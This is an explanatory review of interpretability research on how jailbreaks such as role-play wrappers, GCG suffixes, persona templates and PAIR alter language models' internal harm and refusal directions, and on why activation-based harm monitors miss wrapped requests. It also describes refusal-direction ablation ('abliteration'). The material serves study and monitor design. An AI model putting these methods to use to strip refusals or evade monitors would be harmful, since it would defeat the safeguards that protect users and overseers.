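# Jailbreaks and the harm direction: what successful attacks do to a language model's internal representation of harm

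## The question and the terms it needs

Developers train chat models, the language models behind AI assistants, to answer ordinary requests and refuse harmful ones. A jailbreak is a change to the prompt that makes a model give a harmful answer to a request it had refused before. Ball, Kreuter and Panickssery (2024) use the word this way in *Understanding Jailbreak Success*. While a model reads a prompt, it computes long lists of numbers that differ in a fairly regular way between harmful and harmless requests. Researchers treat this difference as an internal signal of harm, but they disagree about what a successful jailbreak does to it.

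Take a request for an article claiming that a US president is addicted to heroin. Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, put it to Meta's Llama-3 70B, which replied that it could not defame anybody. Now suppose that the same sentence stands inside a role-play, with a persona for the model to adopt, a scenario that makes the request part of the job, and rules about how to answer. The request is as visible as before, yet models that refuse such requests when users put them directly often answer them in this form. Chowdhury, Chang and Li (2026), in *The Safety Relay in Roleplay Jailbreaks*, measured the effect on four open models of 7 to 14 billion parameters, with requests from two safety benchmarks and four role-plays of their own. The models refused between 41.0% and 99.4% of the direct requests, depending on the model and the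 benchmark. Under role-play the figure fell to between 0 and 10.4%. (For the Llama and Qwen models the role-play prompts also lacked a one-line system message that the direct ones carried, so some of the drop may have another cause.)

A jailbreak's wrapper is the text it puts around a request, and a plain harmful prompt is a harmful request without a wrapper. A jailbreak is successful if the model refuses the plain prompt but gives a harmful answer to the altered one. It fails if the model still refuses.

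The wrapper may work by changing how the model processes the request, so that the internal difference between harmful and harmless has faded by the time the answer begins. The model would then no longer represent the request as harmful, and so would not refuse it. Ball and colleagues looked for an effect of this kind. The other possibility is that the harm signal is still there but fails to produce a refusal. This requires harmfulness and refusal to be separable inside the model, and *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately* (Zhao, Huang and colleagues, 2025) argues that they are. Both explanations could be true, for different attacks or at different places in one prompt.

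This matters to anyone who wants to build a monitor, a program that reads a model's internal state and raises an alarm before the answer starts. A monitor can catch harmful prompts that the model is about to answer only if the harm signal survives the wrapper. Reading that signal takes little extra computation, since the model has already produced the internal state. Doda (2026), in *Before the Last Token*, describes what a missed signal means for SafeSwitch, a system in which a small classifier reads one internal state at the end of the prompt and switches on a separate refusal component when the score is high. When the classifier misses a harmful prompt, that component never runs and the request goes through.

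Reading a model's internal states requires access to its weights, so most of the evidence comes from open-weight models of 0.5 to 9 billion parameters. It is unclear whether this evidence carries over to the far larger models behind commercial assistants.

### Activations, layers and tokens

A language model splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and represents each token as a vector, often several thousand numbers long. The vectors pass through a stack of layers (Llama-3.1-8B has 32). In each layer, an attention module brings in information from other tokens, a second module transforms each token's vector separately, and the layer adds both results to the token's vector. This running total is called the residual stream. Its value for prompt $x$ at layer $\ell$ and token $t$ is an activation, written $h^{(\ell,t)}(x)$.

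In these models, each token can attend only to itself and earlier tokens, so its activations can carry information about everything before it but nothing after it. This makes the end of the prompt the natural place to read activations, but two tokens could count as the end. Chat models wrap the user's message in a chat template, which uses a few special tokens to mark where the user's turn stops and the assistant's begins. The last instruction token is the final token of the user's own text, and the last prompt token is the final token of the template, just before the answer. Activations at both tokens can carry information about the whole request, but Zhao and colleagues found that they carry different information.

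The names of token positions can mislead. Ball and colleagues use "last instruction token" for the tag that closes the instruction, which belongs to the template. If a role-play continues after the request, the last instruction token comes at the end of the wrapper, possibly far from the harmful text. Chowdhury and colleagues avoid this problem by averaging over the tokens of the request itself, and separately over the template tokens that introduce the answer.

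Saying that a model "registers harm" means little without specifying the layer and token, because the result can depend on that choice. *Faithful Latent Harm Monitors Work No Better Than the Models Own Behaviour* (2026) gives the example of a harmless prompt that asks for four synonyms of "happy" that the user can "murder" in an essay's opening paragraph. The paper tests the prompt with Latent Guard, a monitor built by Zhao and colleagues that compares a prompt's activation with the averages for harmful and harmless prompts. Llama-3-8B answers the prompt, and Latent Guard flags it only at the last instruction token. Gemma-3-12B refuses it, and Latent Guard flags it only at the template token, so in that case the flag merely matches the model's mistake.

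### Directions

Think of each activation as a point in a space with thousands of dimensions. If harmful prompts lie on average to one side of harmless ones, the arrow from the harmless average to the harmful average is a direction. To find it, researchers run the model on a harmful set $D^+$ and a harmless set $D^-$, record the activation at the same layer and token each time, and subtract one mean from the other:

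$$v^{(\ell,t)} = \frac{1}{|D^+|}\sum_{x\in D^+} h^{(\ell,t)}(x)\;-\;\frac{1}{|D^-|}\sum_{x\in D^-} h^{(\ell,t)}(x)$$

This is the difference of means. Arditi and colleagues and Zhao and colleagues both use it. *HARC* (Chua, Wu and colleagues, 2026) also uses it, then scales the result to length one. A harm direction is one along which harmful prompts score higher than harmless ones. A refusal direction has a stricter definition based on behaviour. Adding it makes the model refuse, and removing it makes the model comply. Researchers usually take the refusal direction at the last prompt token.

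The subtraction captures everything that differs between the two sets. If the harmful set consists of curt commands and the harmless set of chatty questions, the "harm" direction will partly represent curtness. Chowdhury and colleagues therefore wrote a benign partner for every harmful request, with the same topic, grammatical form and requested output. The harmful-benign contrast is the difference of means over matched prompts in the same format.

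Given a direction, one can ask how far along it a new prompt lies. The projection is the length of the activation's component in that direction, and the cosine similarity divides this by the activation's own length:

$$\mathrm{proj}_v(h)=\frac{h\cdot v}{\|v\|}\qquad\qquad \cos(h,v)=\frac{h\cdot v}{\|h\|\,\|v\|}$$

In two dimensions, the activation $(3,4)$ has projection 3 and cosine 0.6 on the direction $(1,0)$. Doubling the activation raises the projection to 6 and keeps the cosine at 0.6, so a wrapper that only lengthens activations changes the projection but not the cosine. For scale, Zhao and colleagues found that instructions the model refused had an average cosine of 0.57 with the refusal direction, compared with −0.14 for instructions it accepted.

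Studies build their own scores from these parts. Zhao and colleagues take the cosine with the harmful average minus the cosine with the harmless average, and count a positive result as harmful. Chowdhury and colleagues compare two contrasts, $r$ from plain prompts and $\delta$ from wrapped ones:

$$\rho(\delta\mid r)=\frac{\langle\delta,r\rangle}{\|r\|^2}$$

A value near 1 means the contrast keeps its strength along the original direction, and a value near 0 means little of it remains there. $\rho$ describes groups of prompts, but a monitor has to judge each prompt separately, and a large gap between two group averages does not guarantee that it can.

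Projections and cosines describe a model's activations but don't show whether the model uses a direction. To test that, researchers change the activations and see how the answer changes. Steering adds the direction or a multiple of it to the activation, as in $h' = h + v$. Ablation removes the activation's component along the direction, $h' = h - \hat v\hat v^{\top}h$, where $\hat v$ is $v$ scaled to length one. Arditi and colleagues did both with the refusal direction. When they added it, Gemma 7B refused to list the health benefits of yoga, on the ground that yoga can be dangerous. When they ablated it, Llama-3 70B wrote the article about the president.

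Steering experiments need a control, since any large change to a model's activations can disrupt its output. Ball and colleagues tried to stop successful jailbreaks by steering, and for comparison they also steered with a random vector of the same length. The random vector stopped between 29% and 43% of the jailbreaks, depending on the model, sometimes by causing broken answers.

### Probes and error rates

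A probe is a small classifier that learns from labelled examples which combination of an activation's numbers separates harmful prompts from harmless ones. Training fits the probe to that separation directly, whereas the difference of means only connects the average activations of the two groups. Doda's probes reduce the activation at the last prompt token to 64 numbers and classify those as safe or unsafe. A geometric monitor instead flags a prompt by where its activations lie, for example by their projection on a harm direction.

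Each of these detectors gives a prompt a score and raises an alarm if the score is above a chosen threshold. AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) measures performance without depending on a particular threshold. It is the probability that a randomly chosen harmful prompt scores higher than a randomly chosen harmless one, so 0.5 is chance and 1.0 is perfect ranking. Detection at 1% false alarms is the share of harmful prompts a detector catches when the threshold is set so that 1% of harmless prompts trigger an alarm. At that threshold, a service that receives a million harmless prompts a day would get 10,000 false alarms a day.

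A probe's false-alarm rate can rise sharply while its AUROC stays almost the same. *Breaking Refusal in the First Half* (2026) reports harm probes with AUROC between 0.990 and 1.000 on ordinary prompts in four small models. On XSTest, a harder test that mixes unsafe requests with safe ones that sound alarming, a probe trained on one harmful dataset had an AUROC of 0.79 and flagged 12% of the safe prompts. When a second harmful dataset was added to its training, the AUROC was 0.78, but the probe flagged 64% of the safe prompts. It still ranked unsafe prompts above safe ones about as well as before, but it now scored most of the safe prompts above the threshold.

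The choice of harmless prompts matters as much. In *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?* (2026), a probe in the middle layers reached an AUROC of 0.933 and blocked 89 of 100 plain harmful prompts. Its threshold flagged only 1.8% of the harmless text used for calibration, but 26% of the harmless prompts from the benchmark. A second probe, in an early layer, separated two harmless collections of text (AUROC 0.866) better than it separated harmful from harmless (0.643), so it was largely detecting topic.

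### Attacks and what counts as success

Five families of attack recur in the literature. Optimised suffixes are strings of tokens, mostly gibberish, that make the model likely to comply when added to the end of a request. An algorithm, usually GCG (Greedy Coordinate Gradient), searches for them. Persuasive rewriting rephrases the request using the techniques people use to persuade each other. Persona templates, such as DAN, are ready-made prompts that give the model a character to play and leave a slot for the request. In PAIR, a second language model repeatedly rewrites the request, guided by the target model's replies. Code obfuscation, as in CodeAttack, hides the request in a programming task.

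Suffixes and persona templates normally keep the original request word for word, while the other attacks reword it. This complicates any comparison of harm signals, because a lower score after rewording might correctly reflect a milder text.

Whether an attack succeeds also depends on the model. Ball and colleagues ran 25 types of jailbreak on 352 harmful requests, and GCG succeeded on 85.5% of the requests with Vicuna 13B and 12.8% with MPT 7B.

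Those percentages depend on how the answers are scored. A simple method, refusal-phrase matching, counts an answer as a refusal if it contains a phrase such as "I'm sorry" or "As an AI". It therefore counts an answer that apologises and then gives full instructions as a refusal, and nonsense as compliance. Arditi and colleagues acknowledge that the method tests neither coherence nor harm, so they added a safety score from Llama Guard 2, a model trained to recognise harmful content.

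Judging the content of the answers is better, though judges also make mistakes. Ball and colleagues used Llama Guard 2 and Llama 3 as judges, and measured a success rate of 84.9% on Qwen 14B for an attack that splits the request into pieces. When they read the answers, they found that the model had often just repeated the question, so they dropped the attack for that model. Chowdhury and colleagues have their judge label each answer as refusal, harmful compliance (which includes help that follows a disclaimer) or other. But they form their main comparison groups by whether the refusal disappeared, so the group with reversed refusals also contains harmless answers, and people did not check a representative sample of the labels. A model that has failed to understand a request may well show a weak harm signal, and counting its answer as a successful jailbreak would then make jailbreaks appear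 to weaken the signal.

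## Harm directions found with ordinary prompts

The best-known direction in this field is a refusal direction. Arditi and colleagues ran 13 open chat models, with 1.8 to 72 billion parameters, on 128 harmful and 128 harmless instructions. For each model, they computed a candidate direction at every layer and each template token after the user's text, by taking the difference between the mean activations on the two sets. They tested the candidates on a second set of prompts and kept the one that controlled refusal best while changing the model's other behaviour very little.

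In every model, ablating a single direction at all layers and tokens removed most refusals of 100 harmful test requests, and adding it at one layer made the model refuse harmless ones. Arditi and colleagues also made the ablation permanent by editing the weights so that no part of the model could write along the direction. After the edit, Llama-3 70B scored 79.8% on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, compared with 79.9% before. Volunteers have since published many models edited this way, called abliterated models.

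The data can't establish that this direction is the model's sense of harm. Chat models refuse nearly all the harmful instructions in such a set and answer nearly all the harmless ones, so any direction that separates harmful from harmless prompts also separates refused prompts from answered ones. The selection step then favours the candidate with the most control over refusal. Other researchers often took the direction for the model's sense of harm because it is the difference between harmful and harmless prompts. Zhao and colleagues cite several papers that do this, including one that describes ablation as making the model see a request as harmless.

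One of Arditi and colleagues' own results suggests that the model can still recognize some harm after the edit. Without a system message (a standing instruction placed before the user's text), the edited Llama-2 7B gave harmful answers to 79.9% of 159 test requests. With Llama 2's default system message, which tells the model to avoid harmful content, it gave harmful answers to 22.6%. Arditi and colleagues suspect that the edit doesn't impair the model's ability to follow instructions. If so, the model must still have some way of telling which content is harmful.

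### Prompts on which harm and refusal come apart

To separate harm from refusal, researchers need harmful requests that a model answers and harmless ones that it refuses. Zhao and colleagues collected both kinds of mistake from Llama-2-7B, Llama-3-8B and Qwen2-7B. Llama-3-8B, for instance, refused to explain how to "strangle options to maximise my money", although strangling options is a trading strategy.

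They had reason to suspect that the two signals sit at different tokens. When they cut the template tokens that follow the user's text, refusal of plain harmful prompts fell from 96.0% to 58.9% on Llama 3, from 98.0% to 81.3% on Qwen2 and from 100% to 85.3% on Llama 2. Much of the refusal seems to form at the template tokens, but a prompt without them is unusual input for a chat model, which could itself disturb the model's behaviour.

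For the main test, Zhao and colleagues computed two centres at each layer: the average activation of harmful prompts that the models refused, and that of harmless prompts that the models answered. They then used cosine similarity to check which centre was closer to the prompts that the models handled wrongly. At the last instruction token, harmful requests that the model answered were on average closer to the harmful centre, and harmless requests that it refused were closer to the harmless centre. At the last prompt token the pattern reversed, and prompts grouped by whether the model was about to refuse or answer, though on Llama 2 this happened only in later layers. They also tested neighbouring tokens, but both kinds of mistake grouped by harm in all three models only at the last instruction token.

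The test is weaker than it sounds. For the last instruction token, the paper's appendix indicates that a harmful request counted as answered if the model answered it without the template tokens. The model would have refused some of those requests in a normal chat, and requests it normally refuses are expected to lie near the harmful centre anyway.

Harm scores also vary widely between single prompts. When Zhao and colleagues used the score to classify prompts, it correctly classified 93.9% of the harmful requests that Llama 2 had answered, but only 59.3% of those that Llama 3 had answered and 54.6% for Qwen2. These requests came mostly from a benchmark that includes milder material. So even without a jailbreak, models answer some harmful prompts that have a high harm score and some that have a low one. These two cases correspond to the two explanations of jailbreaks.

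### Steering with the two directions

Zhao and colleagues took a harm direction from the last instruction token. They took a refusal direction from the last prompt token, using refused and accepted instructions. Adding either direction can make a model refuse harmless requests. On Llama 3, the harm direction produced refusals in 94% of cases at its best layer (layer 9), and the refusal direction did so in 100% (layer 11). The harm direction had a much weaker effect on Llama 2 and Qwen2. They suggest that models base refusal on the harm signal, but that the signal isn't always enough to trigger it.

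On Llama 2, the two directions have an average cosine of about 0.1, an angle of roughly 84 degrees. Two random directions in the model's 4,096-dimensional space would usually have a cosine within 0.03 of zero, so the harm and refusal directions do overlap slightly. The low cosine doesn't prove that they have different functions, because activations at different tokens differ for many reasons unrelated to harm. To test that, Zhao and colleagues needed a case in which harm and refusal would lead the model to answer with different words.

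In the reply-inversion task, the prompt states what a user wants and then asks whether this could cause harm. The model must answer "Certainly" if it could and "No" otherwise. In an ordinary chat, a model begins to comply with "Certainly" and to refuse with "No", so in this task the correct answer to a harmful request is the word that normally signals compliance.

Suppose the request is harmless, such as how to kill the lights in a room. Without steering, the model answers "No". Adding a direction that only makes the model more inclined to refuse should leave that answer unchanged, because "No" is already the word associated with refusal. If the direction instead makes the request look more harmful, the answer should change to "Certainly". For harmful requests, researchers reverse the test by subtracting the directions. The table gives the results on Qwen2.

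| Request | Answer without steering | Change to the activations | Effect on the answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmless | "No" | add harm direction | shifts to "Certainly" |
| Harmless | "No" | add refusal direction | mostly stays "No" |
| Harmful | "Certainly" | subtract harm direction | shifts to "No" |
| Harmful | "Certainly" | subtract refusal direction | stays "Certainly" |

Subtracting the refusal direction on harmless requests tended to produce "Certainly", so an unchanged answer doesn't mean that the direction had no effect in this task. It affected the choice between a refusing and a complying word. Zhao and colleagues found similar patterns on Llama 3. When they reworded the question to ask whether the request encourages wrongdoing or conflicts with ethical standards, the harm direction still changed the answer. The harm direction may therefore represent something broader than harm,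 such as a general sense that a request is wrong.

They added the harm direction only to the tokens before the question, to change how the model read the request. The refusal direction had almost no effect there, so they added it to all the input tokens, including the template tokens just before the answer. Adding a direction at those last tokens can change the first word of the answer directly, however the model has read the request. Applying both directions at the same tokens would be a fairer comparison. Still, the harm direction was added only to earlier tokens and changed the answer through the model's reading of the request, which is the strongest evidence in the paper that the direction represents a judgement about harm.

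Fine-tuning gives further evidence that refusal can change while the harm signal stays. Zhao and colleagues trained models on 50 to 400 harmful requests paired with compliant answers. The models then began to answer new harmful requests, but the harm score at the last instruction token barely changed. At the last prompt token, the harmful prompts that the retrained models now answered still differed from harmless prompts along a direction that controls refusal. Adding this direction made the models refuse harmless requests. The models answered both groups of prompts before this change, so the last prompt token holds more than the model's decision.

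### Twelve small models and two ways of reading a layer

*Harmful Intent as a Geometrically Recoverable Feature of LLM Residual Streams* (Llorente-Saguer, 2026) measured harm directions in twelve models, all smaller than the three that Zhao and colleagues studied, with 0.5 to 1.3 billion parameters. The twelve include a base model without chat training, a chat model, and an abliterated chat model from each of four families (Qwen2.5, Qwen3.5, Llama-3.2 and Gemma-3).

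The training data were 100 direct harmful instructions from AdvBench and 100 harmless everyday instructions from Alpaca. In the copies that Llorente-Saguer used, every AdvBench prompt ended in a full stop and almost no Alpaca prompt did, so a classifier that looked only at the final punctuation mark could separate the two sets with an AUROC above 0.99. He therefore removed final punctuation from all prompts before taking any measurements.

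This could also affect other work, because Arditi and colleagues and Zhao and colleagues both used AdvBench and Alpaca, among other datasets. A direction taken at the last instruction token would be especially affected, because that token would be the full stop. How much this affected earlier directions depends on which copy of the data each study used and whether the data was cleaned. But the reply-inversion result is hard to explain this way, because a direction that represented only a full stop should not make a model reply that a harmless request could cause harm.

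With punctuation gone, the two groups still separated well. Llorente-Saguer took the difference of means and then adjusted it so that as many harmful prompts as possible scored above harmless ones. The adjusted direction had a mean AUROC of 0.982 over the twelve models, and the plain difference of means had 0.975. The evaluation included harmful prompts from two other benchmarks and the safe prompts from XSTest, none of which he had used for fitting. (Detection at 1% false alarms was lower, at 79.7% on average.)

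Some of this success may come from style. A random direction had an AUROC between 0.54 and 0.74, depending on the model, once its sign was chosen to fit the data, so the harmful and harmless sets must differ in ways that have little to do with one special direction. XSTest's safe prompts sound alarming, yet the directions separated harmful prompts from them slightly better than from Alpaca prompts. It may have helped that many XSTest prompts are questions, whereas AdvBench consists of instructions. Probes did much worse in *Breaking Refusal in the First Half*, where the safe and unsafe prompts both came from XSTest.

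The comparison with abliterated models is less open to this objection, because every version of a model read the same prompts. Removing the direction that makes a model refuse hardly changed how well its activations separated harmful from harmless requests. Llorente-Saguer reports a difference in AUROC of at most 0.003 between chat models and their abliterated versions. The paper's results for single models show slightly larger but still small gaps in two families (0.988 against 0.981 for Qwen2.5, and 0.979 against 0.974 for Qwen3.5).

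These results depend on how a whole prompt is turned into a single vector. Llorente-Saguer mainly used max-pooling, which takes the highest value that each number in the activation reaches at any token of the prompt. He also used the activation at the last prompt token alone, as Arditi and colleagues did. He applied both methods to the four chat models, with the same prompts and chat template. At the same layer, the two resulting directions were 73 degrees apart on average, with a range from 63 to 78 degrees at the layers chosen for max-pooling.

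Each direction separated harmful from harmless prompts almost perfectly on vectors from its own method and fairly well on vectors from the other, with AUROCs between 0.91 and 0.99. Llorente-Saguer calls the directions nearly orthogonal (at right angles), which is slightly overstated. An angle of 73 degrees means a cosine of about 0.3, well above what two unrelated directions would have in spaces of 896 to 2,048 dimensions. The directions share a component, although most of each is perpendicular to the other.

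### Projecting out and refitting

If harm occupied only one direction, removing that direction should remove the ability to detect harm. To test this, Llorente-Saguer scaled the difference of means to length one, giving $\hat w$, and ablated $\hat w$ from every activation. He then searched the altered activations for a new direction that ranked harmful prompts above harmless ones, and measured how well it did so on prompts not used in the search.

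With max-pooling on the plain text of the prompts, the mean AUROC over the four chat models fell to 0.598, and two models were close to chance. At the last prompt token, the mean fell to 0.780. That drop may be larger, because two tables in the paper give different values for Llama-3.2, 0.813 and 0.601, on what appears to be the same test at that token. Llorente-Saguer concludes that each method of reading finds a harm signal concentrated in one direction.

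But arithmetic alone predicts a large drop. Since $\hat w$ points along the difference between the two means, subtracting it makes the means equal:

$$\mu'_{+}-\mu'_{-} = (\mu_{+}-\mu_{-}) - \hat w\,\hat w^{\top}(\mu_{+}-\mu_{-}) = 0$$

After that, harmful and harmless training prompts have the same average score along every direction, so a new direction can separate them only by differences in the shape of the two groups. This happens no matter how many features originally separated them. For example, if two unrelated features are each 1 for harmful prompts and 0 for harmless ones, harmful prompts lie at (1, 1) and harmless ones at (0, 0), and the difference of means points along the diagonal. Removing the diagonal component moves both groups to the same point, even though either feature alone would have separated them. The drop is therefore weak evidence that harm lies in a single direction.

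A variant of the test avoids this problem. Llorente-Saguer removed the direction he had found at the last prompt token from the max-pooled vectors, then searched them for a direction again. The AUROC changed by at most 0.010 for plain text and at most 0.020 for text in the chat template, where the largest change was an increase. The difference of means in the max-pooled vectors also kept between 89% and 99% of its length. The arithmetic does not guarantee this result, and it shows that most of what separates the max-pooled vectors lies outside the direction that separates activations at the last prompt token.

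Llorente-Saguer concludes from this that a probe finds a direction specific to the protocol, meaning the researcher's choice of tokens, pooling and prompt format. Two ways of reading the same layer led to very different directions, each with a near-perfect AUROC, so a high AUROC does not show which direction the model uses, or whether it uses either. He argues that finding out requires intervening on the model, as Zhao and colleagues did, or breaking its activations down into features in some other way.

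The conclusion is sound as a warning about probes, but the 73-degree angle has at least two possible explanations. The first is that max-pooling builds a vector from values that may come from many different tokens, so the result need not match any activation the model computes. That alone could make a direction found in such vectors differ from one found at a real token. The second is that the methods may detect different things. If the last prompt token mostly carries refusal and the tokens of the request carry harm, as Zhao and colleagues argue, the directions should differ even if each matches something real in the model. Llorente-Saguer accepts that his measurements can't show whether the directions are two views of one feature or two separate features.

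### Kinds of harm

The harmful prompts discussed so far covered many topics, including hate speech, fraud and weapons. Zhao and colleagues also computed a separate harm direction for each category in a labelled set of harmful questions. On Qwen2, the harm direction for hate, harassment and violence had an average cosine similarity of 0.6 with those of the other categories. For the refusal directions, the same comparison gave 0.89. The refusal direction therefore looks much the same across categories, while the harm direction varies more.

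The difference shows up in steering too. Zhao and colleagues gave Qwen2 the reply-inversion task with requests from the hate category and subtracted harm directions to make them look harmless. Subtracting the direction for hate itself made the model answer "No" to every request at the best layer. Subtracting the direction for adult content had the same effect, but the model answered "No" in only 32% of cases with the direction for political campaigning and 52% with the average of all the category directions. An overall harm direction can therefore have much less control over a given kind of request than a direction made for that kind.

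Shah, Angeline and colleagues (2025) came to what looks like the opposite view in *Death by a Thousand Directions*. They trained a probe on Llama-3.1-8B for each of 55 subcategories of harm, then measured how many perpendicular axes it takes to describe the probes' 55 directions. At every layer but one, a single axis accounted for at least 95% of the directions' combined squared length. By this measure, nearly all the probes point the same way.

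Shah and colleagues then removed each probe's direction from the activations and trained a new probe on what was left. The new probes were again highly accurate, and most of them lined up along a second axis. This is compatible with Llorente-Saguer's drop to near chance because the two tests removed different directions. Llorente-Saguer removed the difference of means, which generally isn't the direction a trained probe learns. After Shah and colleagues removed the learned direction, the averages of the two groups could still differ, and a new probe could use that difference. Their result shows that a probe need not use all the information that separates harmful prompts from harmless ones.

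The single axis deserves some caution because Shah and colleagues had only ten harmful prompts per subcategory and ten harmless ones from Alpaca. If every probe used the same ten harmless prompts, all 55 could have learned to recognise those prompts. The probes' trigger words suggest something similar, since "The", "Halifax" and "Fairfield" were among the strongest for both the weapons probe and the data-theft probe, at different layers. Average accuracy fell from 0.90 to 0.65 on new data, where the harmless prompts were school mathematics problems.

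Ablation raises further doubt about whether Llama 3.1 uses these directions to decide what to refuse. The unmodified model responded safely to 89 of 100 harmful requests. It responded safely to 91 when Shah and colleagues removed all 55 directions at five layers, and to the same number when they removed only the main axis. Arditi and colleagues eliminated most refusals by removing one direction, but they removed it at every layer, and a model might rebuild a signal that is missing at only five. Even so, the probes' directions, which predicted harm, were not necessary for refusal in this test.

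Refusal may have several dimensions as well. In *The Hidden Dimensions of LLM Alignment*, Pan, Liu and colleagues (2025) trained Llama 3.1 8B to refuse harmful requests more often and examined how the training shifted its activations. One main direction in the shift predicted refusal, and smaller directions at right angles to it responded to features such as role-play and hypothetical stories. Some directions that barely overlapped with an ordinary refusal direction also predicted refusal well, and Pan and colleagues infer that the ordinary direction combines several features. Their training data included jailbreaks, so these results don't come from ordinary prompts alone. Their method also detects only what training changed, so, as they point out, anything the model could already recognise, such as toxic text, may not appear in the shift.

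### What a harm direction can mean

A harm direction is thus specific to the pooling method and the set of prompts, as well as to the model, layer and token. A high score along it does not show that the model is judging the request as a person would. Llorente-Saguer's base models, which had no chat training to teach them to refuse, separated harmful from harmless prompts with AUROCs between 0.970 and 0.987, about as well as the chat models. The signal that detectors read therefore comes largely from learning to predict text. Chat training could teach a model to use this signal, but a detector's ability to read it is not evidence that the model does so.

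A low score can also mislead. In all three versions of Qwen2.5, the AUROC of the projection fell below 0.80 somewhere between layers 2 and 20. Over the same layers, a score based on the angle between an activation and another fitted direction stayed above 0.95. The activations still differed between harmful and harmless prompts in these layers, but the projection on that harm direction was a poor measure of the difference. Anyone who looked only at the projection might have concluded that the model stops representing harm in its middle layers and starts again near the end.

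The same mistake is possible with a jailbreak. A wrapper adds tokens, changes the style of the prompt and may make one kind of harm look like another. Each of these changes can lower the projection on a direction fitted to short, direct commands, even if the harm is still readable in another direction or at another token. The model may also answer when the projection stays high, since Llama 2 and Qwen2 often complied with harmless requests even after Zhao and colleagues had pushed them along the harm direction.

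## Why successful jailbreaks should be compared with ordinary harmful prompts

Testing a harm detector on plain harmful prompts shows that a model's activations contain a readable harm signal when nobody tries to hide the request, but it can't show what an attack does to that signal. Llorente-Saguer, for example, evaluated his directions only on single English prompts with clean formatting. His high AUROCs are consistent with both explanations of jailbreaks, because a role-play prompt might leave the signal he measured unchanged or remove it.

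To measure how a jailbreak affects a probe's detection of harmful requests, researchers have to test the same requests with and without the jailbreak. If the requests differed, the jailbroken ones might be detected less often because they were milder. Doda tested his probes on harmful requests that were not in their training data, both on their own and inside jailbreak templates. On Llama-3.1-8B, the probe at the last prompt token detected 95.0% of the plain requests and 72.2% of those in templates. On OLMo3-7B, detection fell from 95.0% to 63.6%. The probes also detected more than 96% of the plain harmful requests from two other benchmarks, so they do not fail on every unfamiliar set of prompts.

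The drop still has several possible causes. The templates may have weakened the harm signal, or moved all prompts, harmful or not, to a region where the probe works badly. Doda's main tests can't separate these causes because none of their harmless prompts used a template. His jailbreak set also includes harmful requests wrapped in templates whether or not they got a harmful answer.

### Four groups to compare with

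A study of successful jailbreaks can set them beside four other groups of prompts.

| Comparison group | What the comparison can isolate | What else may differ |
|---|---|---|
| Plain harmful prompts | the total effect of the attack | format, and whether the model answers |
| Failed jailbreaks | what goes with success | the request and the wrapper |
| Harmless requests in the same wrapper | harm, with the effect of format removed | little, if the requests match |
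| Plain harmless prompts | very little | harm, format, length and source |

Plain harmful prompts are the natural baseline for successful jailbreaks because the model refused the plain version and answered the altered one, so some difference between them must explain the answer. If the harm signal is equally strong in both, a loss of that signal can't be the explanation. If the signal is weaker in the jailbreak, the comparison shows the attack's total effect on it, but not how much of that effect comes from format alone.

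Failed jailbreaks are a useful comparison for successful ones because they are also harmful prompts that have been altered. In *Measuring the Wrong Thing*, Luo, Deng and colleagues (2026) put 100 harmful requests into five families of wrapper and ran them on Llama-3.1-8B. The attack worked on 27 requests and failed on 73. To score harm, they inserted a few trained vectors at a fixed place near the start of the prompt, measured how strongly the prompt's last token attended to them, and used a classifier to convert the result into a number between 0 and 1. This score is not a projection onto a harm direction. A randomly chosen successful attack had only a 22% chance of scoring above a randomly chosen failed one.

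Part of that gap came from differences between the wrappers. Three of the five families produced just two successes each, and the other two produced the remaining 21 of the 27, so comparing successes with failures partly means comparing different kinds of wrapper. When Luo and colleagues measured each score relative to its family's average, the 22% rose to 33%, which means the successes still scored lower, but by less.

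The features that distinguish successful jailbreaks from failed ones may also differ between attack families. *What Features in Prompts Jailbreak LLMs?* (2024) reports probes that predict success from a model's activations, trained on 10,800 attempts with 35 attack methods. The probes were accurate on the kinds of attack in their training data, but how well they transferred to other kinds depended on the attack family.

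Failed jailbreaks can also be too rare to give a reliable average for comparison. One of the role-plays that Chowdhury and colleagues tried on Llama-3.1-8B reversed 453 refusals and left four in place. Qwen3-14B, in its ordinary mode, refused none of the role-play prompts.

Harmless requests in the same wrapper show what the wrapper does by itself. *Locating and Steering Refusal Beyond Attention* shows why they are needed. That paper (2026) describes a detector, trained on plain prompts, that flagged every harmful request in a jailbreak template. On its own, this looks like good evidence that the harm signal survives. But the detector also flagged 78% of harmless, if alarming-sounding, requests in the same template, so it was largely responding to the template. When its training data also included wrapped harmless prompts, labelled as harmless, that rate fell to zero, and the detector still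 caught all the harmful prompts, plain and wrapped. (The fix didn't work everywhere. In a hybrid model, it failed at one of the two places where the detector read the model's state.)

Such a wrapper is arguably not harmless. If a user tells a model to drop all its rules and then asks for a cookie recipe, the operator of a monitor might reasonably want an alarm. But the alarm wouldn't show whether the model represents a request as harmful.

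This comparison depends on the quality of the harmless requests. Ball and colleagues had ChatGPT rewrite each harmful question into a harmless one with most of the same words. They used the pairs to find a harm direction, not to test wrappers. Chowdhury and colleagues later found that one of their supposedly harmless requests was still harmful and another was malformed. No independent reviewer had checked the rest.

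Plain harmless prompts are the weakest comparison because they can differ from jailbreaks in almost everything, so a detector that tells them apart may be detecting a long prompt, an odd style or a particular dataset. The source of the prompts matters even without a wrapper. The middle-layer probe in *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?* was by far the better harm detector of the two, yet it also separated two harmless collections of text with an AUROC of 0.792. Llorente-Saguer found a simpler case of the same problem, in which final punctuation nearly separated his two datasets.

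### Common shift and lost contrast

Suppose researchers measure projections on a harm direction at one layer and token, and get the averages below. In both cases, the wrapper lowers the average for harmful prompts from 4 to 1. The cases differ only in how the wrapper changes the average for harmless prompts.

| Invented projections | Harmful | Harmless | Contrast |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain prompts | 4 | 0 | 4 |
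| Wrapped prompts, common shift | 1 | −3 | 4 |
| Wrapped prompts, lost contrast | 1 | 0 | 1 |

In both cases, a monitor with a threshold of 2 catches the average plain harmful prompt but misses the average wrapped one. Researchers who measured only harmful prompts would find the same fall of 3 in both cases and might conclude that the jailbreak had hidden the harm.

In the common-shift case, that conclusion is wrong. The wrapper lowered every score by 3, so harmful prompts still score 4 higher than harmless ones in the same format. The monitor fails because its threshold is too high for wrapped prompts. A threshold of −1 would work for them, but it would also flag plain harmless prompts, which score 0. The monitor would have to account for the format or use a direction that the wrapper doesn't affect.

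In the lost-contrast case, three quarters of the difference is gone. Changing the threshold can't restore it along this direction, although the harm might still be readable along another. The number of prompts a monitor would miss also depends on how widely individual prompts scatter around these averages.

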